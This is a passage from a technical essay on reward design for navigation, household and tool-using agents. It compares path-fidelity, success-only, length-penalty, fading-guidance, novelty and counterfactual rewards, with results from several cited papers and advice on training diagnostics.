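The researchers had to collect preferences while the agent was training. Performance collapsed when all the preferences came from data gathered beforehand, probably because the agent soon reached situations that the old comparisons didn't cover. The reward also had to depend on recent history. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation, as expected, since the aim is to avoid repetition and a single observation doesn't show what came before.

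## Leaving room for good routes that differ from the reference

Rewarding an agent for staying close to a single reference trajectory penalizes other valid solutions. An exact copy gets the highest possible score, so an agent trained on distance alone gains no reward by outdoing the demonstrator. In the mug example, leaving the empty drawer closed lowers the score. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to having language-model agents copy demonstrations before reinforcement learning. They write that copying makes training more stable but hinders the discovery of strategies that the demonstrations lack.

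Li, Wan and colleagues tested how well agents recover after leaving the expert's path. On R2R, they forced each agent to begin with one to three of the actions it rated least probable, then let it continue freely. After three such steps, the success rate of an agent trained only by imitation fell from 79.4% to 74.2%. An agent with further training on success and path length had a slightly larger drop, from 81.9% to 75.4%, but it took much more direct routes when it succeeded. Among successful attempts, the average ratio of the shortest path's length to the distance travelled fell from 0.88 to 0.64 for the imitation-only agent, and only from 0.89 to 0.83 for the agent with further training.

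This counts against copying more than against rewards for closeness, which also let the agent practise on its own attempts.

The objection is weak when the instruction specifies the route or procedure. In the search-and-rescue example, the direct path is more dangerous, so it isn't a better solution. Elkoussy and Perez's agent has to follow a written procedure, so skipping a step is a failure even if the answer is right. The objection is strongest in tasks such as ALFWorld's, where the agent gets only a goal. Many tasks fall in between. For example, "Check the balance, then pay the cheapest invoice" fixes the order of two steps but not how the agent finds the cheapest invoice. A designer can reward the agent for following the two steps in order and leave the search unconstrained.

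### Checking the result as well as the path

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train tool-using agents in simulated online services, each with its own database. To make a reference, a language model solves each request several times. The program then keeps the best solution, removes redundant calls and marks the arguments whose values make no difference.

Valid attempts can still differ from this reference. Read-only calls, which look something up without changing anything, may come in any order. The final state of the database isn't enough to judge an attempt either, so the reward combines the two:

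$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the calls match the reference, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the database ends up in the right state, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises needlessly long lists of calls.

Suppose the reference route is to look up the price of item A, then the price of item B, and then order A because it is cheaper. The table uses LCS$/n$ for the path match and leaves out the length penalty.

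| Attempt | Path only ($\alpha = 1$) | State only ($\alpha = 0$) | Both ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up B, then A, and orders A | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Looks up A, then B, and orders B | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Orders A without looking anything up | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The path match scores the harmless swap the same as the wrong order, and the state match scores the lucky guess the same as the careful attempt, so only the combination ranks all three sensibly.

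Xu and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and tested the resulting agents on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Accuracy peaked at 41.38% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and was lower at both extremes. The model probably scored 33.50% before training, because their results include a 4-billion-parameter model that started at that score and reached the same 41.38%. The sweep supports using both terms, but a single sweep on one benchmark doesn't show that 0.5 is the right weight elsewhere.

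The harmless swap still lowers the score by 0.17 in the table. A designer can avoid this penalty by enforcing order only where one call needs another's output or changes the database. Xu and colleagues already build a graph of which tools supply inputs to others, but they use it to generate tasks, not to score attempts.

Another option is to keep several references $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and score each attempt $Q$ against the most similar one, $\max_k s(R_k, Q)$, where $s$ is any similarity score. EnvFactory generates several solutions but keeps only one, so it doesn't test this. A few references would miss many good solutions in open-ended tasks such as making coffee, where people's programs overlapped little.

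### Penalising length instead of departures

If the main worry is wandering, the reward doesn't need a reference route at all. Li, Wan and colleagues use

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 d_{th}^2}\right) \mathbb{1}[d < d_{th}] \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\max(0,\; L - L^*)}{L^*},$$

where $d$ is the final distance from the goal, $d_{th}$ the threshold for success, $L$ the length of the agent's path and $L^*$ that of the shortest path. With their $\alpha$ of 0.25, a path half as long again as the shortest loses 0.125, whichever way it goes. For an instructed route that winds, $L^*$ should be the length of the reference, or the penalty will favour short cuts.

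Adding the length penalty to the success term raised success on R2R in unseen buildings from 80.1% to 81.0%, and SPL from 71.1 to 71.9. SPL divided by success, which measures the average efficiency of successful paths, stayed at 0.887, so the whole gain in SPL came from reaching the goal more often.

The penalty also applies to failures, so an attempt that stops immediately gets 0, while one that travels twice the length of the shortest path and fails gets −0.25. If every attempt in a group fails, the agent learns to give up early. Multiplying the penalty by success removes this incentive.

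Hong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLN*, go further and reward only success. They argue that navigation is ultimately about completing the task, so any successful trajectory should earn the reward, whether or not it matches a reference. To test this, they trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with each of two rewards, using GRPO with eight attempts per task. Both rewards are 0 for a failure; for a success, one is always 1, and the other is the length of the reference path divided by the length of the agent's path.

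| Training | R2R-CE success | RxR-CE success | RxR-CE SPL | RxR-CE nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 65.4% | 63.4% | 54.1 | 66.5 |
| Path-efficiency reward | 68.9% | 67.7% | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Success-only reward | 70.1% | 71.0% | 62.1 | 68.4 |

The success-only agent did better on every measure in the table, including SPL, which is almost identical to the other agent's reward. One possible reason is the group-normalisation trap, which affects the efficiency reward when all eight attempts succeed with slightly different path lengths.

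The higher nDTW score shows that an agent can follow routes more closely without being rewarded for it. Failures usually have low nDTW scores, so reaching the goal more often raises the average. But Hong and colleagues did not train an agent with an nDTW reward, so their experiment can't show whether a fidelity reward would have done better or worse. Path efficiency is a poor proxy for fidelity because a wrong route of the right length gets a full score.

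Their main results suggest that a success-only reward doesn't fully control how closely agents follow the reference path. With DAPO and larger batches, success on RxR-CE rose by 11.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while nDTW rose by 5.0 and 11.2 points, respectively. A newer 4-billion-parameter model reached an nDTW score of 80.3, the highest in their comparison with earlier methods. All these agents had first copied expert paths, so they didn't learn to follow routes from the success reward alone.

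Before this stage, Hong and colleagues used distance to the reference only as a threshold. In their version of DAgger, they added the expert's trajectory to the training data if the agent's route strayed far from the reference, and the agent's own trajectory if the route stayed close. This accepts small departures instead of correcting them. The extra data raised success on RxR-CE from 55.3% to 63.4% and the nDTW score from 63.6 to 66.5.

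### Guidance that fades

A reference helps most when the agent rarely succeeds, and hinders it most once the agent could do better than the reference. Li, Wan and colleagues therefore use the expert only for instructions on which all eight of the agent's attempts fail. Once 200 of these have accumulated, they train the agent to copy the expert's actions for them. These updates become rarer as the agent improves. They raised the success rate to 81.9%, from 81.3% for copying the expert first and then using reinforcement learning alone.

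Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, reduce guidance gradually while training a simulated robot arm. After each attempt, a small vision-language model writes a structured diagnosis of what went wrong. A guidance reward $g_t$ then favours steps that bring the camera image closer to the goal and to this feedback, as measured by embeddings. The agent's reward is

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + m_t\, \rho\, g_t, \qquad \rho = \rho_{\min} + (\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min})(1 - P),$$

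where $m_t$ is 1 if the task reward signals failure and 0 otherwise. $P$ is an estimate of competence between 0 and 1. It equals the recent success rate or the squared share of steps that made progress, whichever is larger.

If $\rho$ ranges from 0.05 to 0.5, for example, it is 0.41 at a success rate of 20% and about 0.10 at 90%, provided the progress term is smaller. But if 70% of steps seem to make progress, $\rho$ falls to 0.28 even if the agent has never succeeded. If the embeddings overestimate progress, the guidance can therefore be withdrawn too early.

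On ten Meta-World tasks with goals in random positions, the agent succeeded in 70.4% of attempts, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method. More than half of that gain came from a single button-pressing task. On four tasks from another robot benchmark, Fetch, the success rate was 51.7%, compared with 44.2%, a gain of 7.5 points that the paper wrongly calls a 17% absolute improvement. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed single components on a few Meta-World tasks, the full method beat the best reduced version by 19%. The fading weight was one of those components, so it seems to matter. The schedule doesn't depend on language feedback, so a designer could replace $g_t$ with the gain in nDTW score.

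Qin and colleagues trained a language model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. With no bonus for using the code tool, the model ran into errors and went back to reasoning in text. With a constant bonus, it made more and more tool calls until it ran out of room for the final answer, and accuracy fell. They therefore shrink the bonus during training.

They also have the agent imitate its own past successes instead of an expert's. A stored attempt with reward $R$ gets the advantage

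$$\tilde{A} = R - \operatorname{median}(\bar{R}_1, \dots, \bar{R}_N),$$

where $\bar{R}_1, \dots, \bar{R}_N$ are the average rewards of recent groups. The agent imitates the attempt only if $\tilde{A}$ is positive. As the agent improves, the median rises and weaker old attempts drop out, so no demonstrator sets a ceiling.

On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with GRPO alone, 77.3% when self-imitation was added, and 88.9% when the fading bonus was added too. The bonus appears to lower a 7-billion-parameter model's success from 90.6% to 85.2%, but the ALFWorld figures in the 90.6% row match those in a row for the smaller model with a different algorithm, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

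### Variety among correct attempts

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, reward differences between solutions, but only if the solutions are correct. They work on mathematics problems, where a model that solves an easy problem in every attempt gets no signal from GRPO and tends to settle on a few ways of reasoning. A solution with embedding $z_i$ earns the bonus

$$b_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \left(1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z_i, z')\right),$$

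where $z'$ runs over the other solutions in the group and earlier solutions to the same problem. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its nearest neighbour earns 0.05, and a more distinctive solution with a similarity of 0.7 earns 0.3. Wrong answers earn nothing, however original they are.

The bonus $b_i$ is added after normalisation, so the final advantage is $\hat{A}_i + \gamma b_i$. If it were added before, then in a group of correct answers GRPO would divide the differences in $b_i$ by their own standard deviation, and $\gamma$ would cancel out. A designer can treat fidelity the same way by normalising the success reward first, then adding a small multiple of the difference between each attempt's nDTW score and the group's average, so that small differences in the route produce small updates.

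The table shows average results on six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The full method also restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions.

| Training | Correct in a single attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO with novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Full method, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Full method, $\gamma = 1$ | 52.0% | 73.2% |
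| Full method, $\gamma = 5$ | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The gains are substantial, but too large a bonus makes the model perform worse than plain GRPO. With a second model, the full method gained only 1.0 point with one attempt and 2.6 points with 16.

A novelty bonus would need more caution with household agents, because an agent could earn it by opening a different useless drawer each time, as long as it finished the task. A penalty on excess length would limit that. If the instruction specifies the route, the bonus rewards the agent for departing from it.

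### The extra cabinet

Some detours gather information. Suppose an agent has to put the largest pan on the stove, and it can see a pan on the counter and a closed cabinet. The pan on the counter is the largest in three homes out of four, but in the fourth, the cabinet holds a larger one.

The experts knew their kitchens, so their reference routes go straight to the right pan. In the first kind of home, the expert takes the counter pan, goes to the stove and puts the pan down. In the second kind, the expert opens the cabinet, takes the pan inside, goes to the stove and puts the pan down. One agent always opens the cabinet first and closes it again if the pan inside is smaller. The other always takes the counter pan without checking the cabinet, so it fails in the fourth home.

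The table shows the edit similarity for both agents, with every edit counting as 1. The success-gated score is the same similarity, set to zero for failures.

| Score | Largest pan on the counter (3 of 4 homes) | Largest pan in the cabinet (1 of 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure distance, agent checks | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Pure distance, agent never checks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Success-gated, agent checks | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
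| Success-gated, agent never checks | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual value of checking | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.25 |

The agent that never checks scores higher on average under both distances, even though it fails in a quarter of homes and the agent that checks always succeeds. STeCa's lower weight for roundabout successes creates a similar bias, but it is milder because the weights stay positive.

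Giving the distance less weight helps. If a success gets a reward of $1 - \lambda(1 - s)$, where $s$ is the similarity, and a failure gets 0, the agent that checks averages $1 - 0.3\lambda$ and the agent that doesn't averages 0.75. The agent that checks has the higher average if $\lambda$ is below 0.83. But standard GRPO can undo this. Suppose the largest pan is on the counter and the agent checks in half the attempts in a group. All the attempts succeed, and normalisation makes the small difference in their rewards as large as the gap between success and failure. If there are three such homes for every one where checking helps, training discourages checking however small $\lambda$ is.

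The counterfactual value in the last row doesn't use the reference. A program copies the environment just before the agent opens the cabinet, lets the agent check in one copy but not in the other, and compares the outcomes. In most homes the check makes no difference, but in the fourth it turns a failure into a success. Since the agent can't tell the homes apart beforehand, it learns from the average, which is positive. A small penalty per action would stop it from opening cabinets when checking them never helps.

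Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Seek Before You Move*, use such a comparison to train SeekVLN, a navigation agent that can request views to its left, front and right before it moves. When it does, the program runs a second branch from the same state in which the agent has to move without looking. The reward for looking is

$$r^{\text{cf}} = w \cdot \operatorname{clip}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{h-1} \left(\Delta d_h^{\text{look}} - \Delta d_h^{\text{move}}\right),\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right),$$

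where $\Delta d_h$ is the progress towards the goal at action $h$ in each branch. The clipping limits the effect of any one comparison, and $w$ sets its weight. At the end, the agent also gets $1 + 0.2\,\mathrm{SPL}$ for a success or −0.5 for a failure.

The researchers tested this on 613 R2R-CE routes in unseen buildings.

| Training | Success | Decisions at which the agent looked |
|---|---|---|
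| Imitation only | 60.7% | 15.9% |
| With the outcome reward | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| With outcome and counterfactual rewards | 68.5% | 29.3% |

With the counterfactual reward, the agent looked less often and succeeded more. The gain in success amounts to 21 routes, which could be partly chance. But looks also became more useful, as the share that changed the next action and led to better progress rose from 45.6% to 55.9% during training.

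In another test on 100 routes, the trained agent succeeded on 73% when it chose when to look, 62% when it had to look at every second decision, and 52% when it could never look. The last figure probably exaggerates the value of looking, because the agent had trained with looks available.

The formula measures progress by distance to the goal over a limited number of actions. On winding routes, the gain in nDTW score would again be a better measure. In the pan example, the benefit appears only when the task ends, so both branches would have to run to completion. Either way, the method needs an environment that a program can copy, and every comparison adds computation.

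### What to log during training

The total reward can rise for good or bad reasons, so a designer should log its parts separately, including any that the reward leaves out:

- **Success**, the share of attempts that complete the task.
- **Fidelity**, separately for successes and failures, because the overall average rises whenever success does.
- **Length**, relative to the reference, along with the number of tool calls or looks.
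- **Variety**, meaning how much the successful attempts at the same task differ.

Variety is the hardest of these to measure. Hu and colleagues counted the share of distinct four-word sequences across a model's solutions. DAPO scored slightly higher than their own method (0.59 against 0.58), but it solved only 63.6% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 73.2% for theirs. Solutions can therefore be worded differently but take the same approach. For action lists, the average edit distance between successful attempts is easy to compute, and the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts is a useful check on it. When Hu and colleagues used only the restarts, without the novelty bonus, single-attempt accuracy rose by 0.9 points while success over 16 attempts fell by 1.2 points. A gap like that suggests the model is becoming more reliable on a narrower set of problems.

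| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Fidelity rises while success stalls or falls, and successful attempts become near copies of the reference | Too much weight on the distance |
| Useful checks disappear, and success falls in tasks that need them | Too much weight on the distance |
| Success rises while fidelity among successes falls, and paths become shorter than the instructed route | Too little weight on the distance |
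| Tool calls increase while success falls | A bonus for activity that should have faded |
| Nearly every attempt succeeds, but the policy keeps changing and success starts to slip | Group normalisation is amplifying small differences |

The third pattern is a problem only if the instruction specifies the route. If the instruction gives only a goal, falling fidelity and shorter paths may mean the agent has found a better route than the reference.

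A designer can also add test cases with known answers. One is a reference with a useless step, such as opening the empty drawer in the mug example. If the trained agent opens the drawer in new homes where it has no reason to, the distance probably has too much weight. Another is an instruction that describes a long route to a goal when there is an obvious short cut. If the agent takes the short cut, the distance needs more weight.
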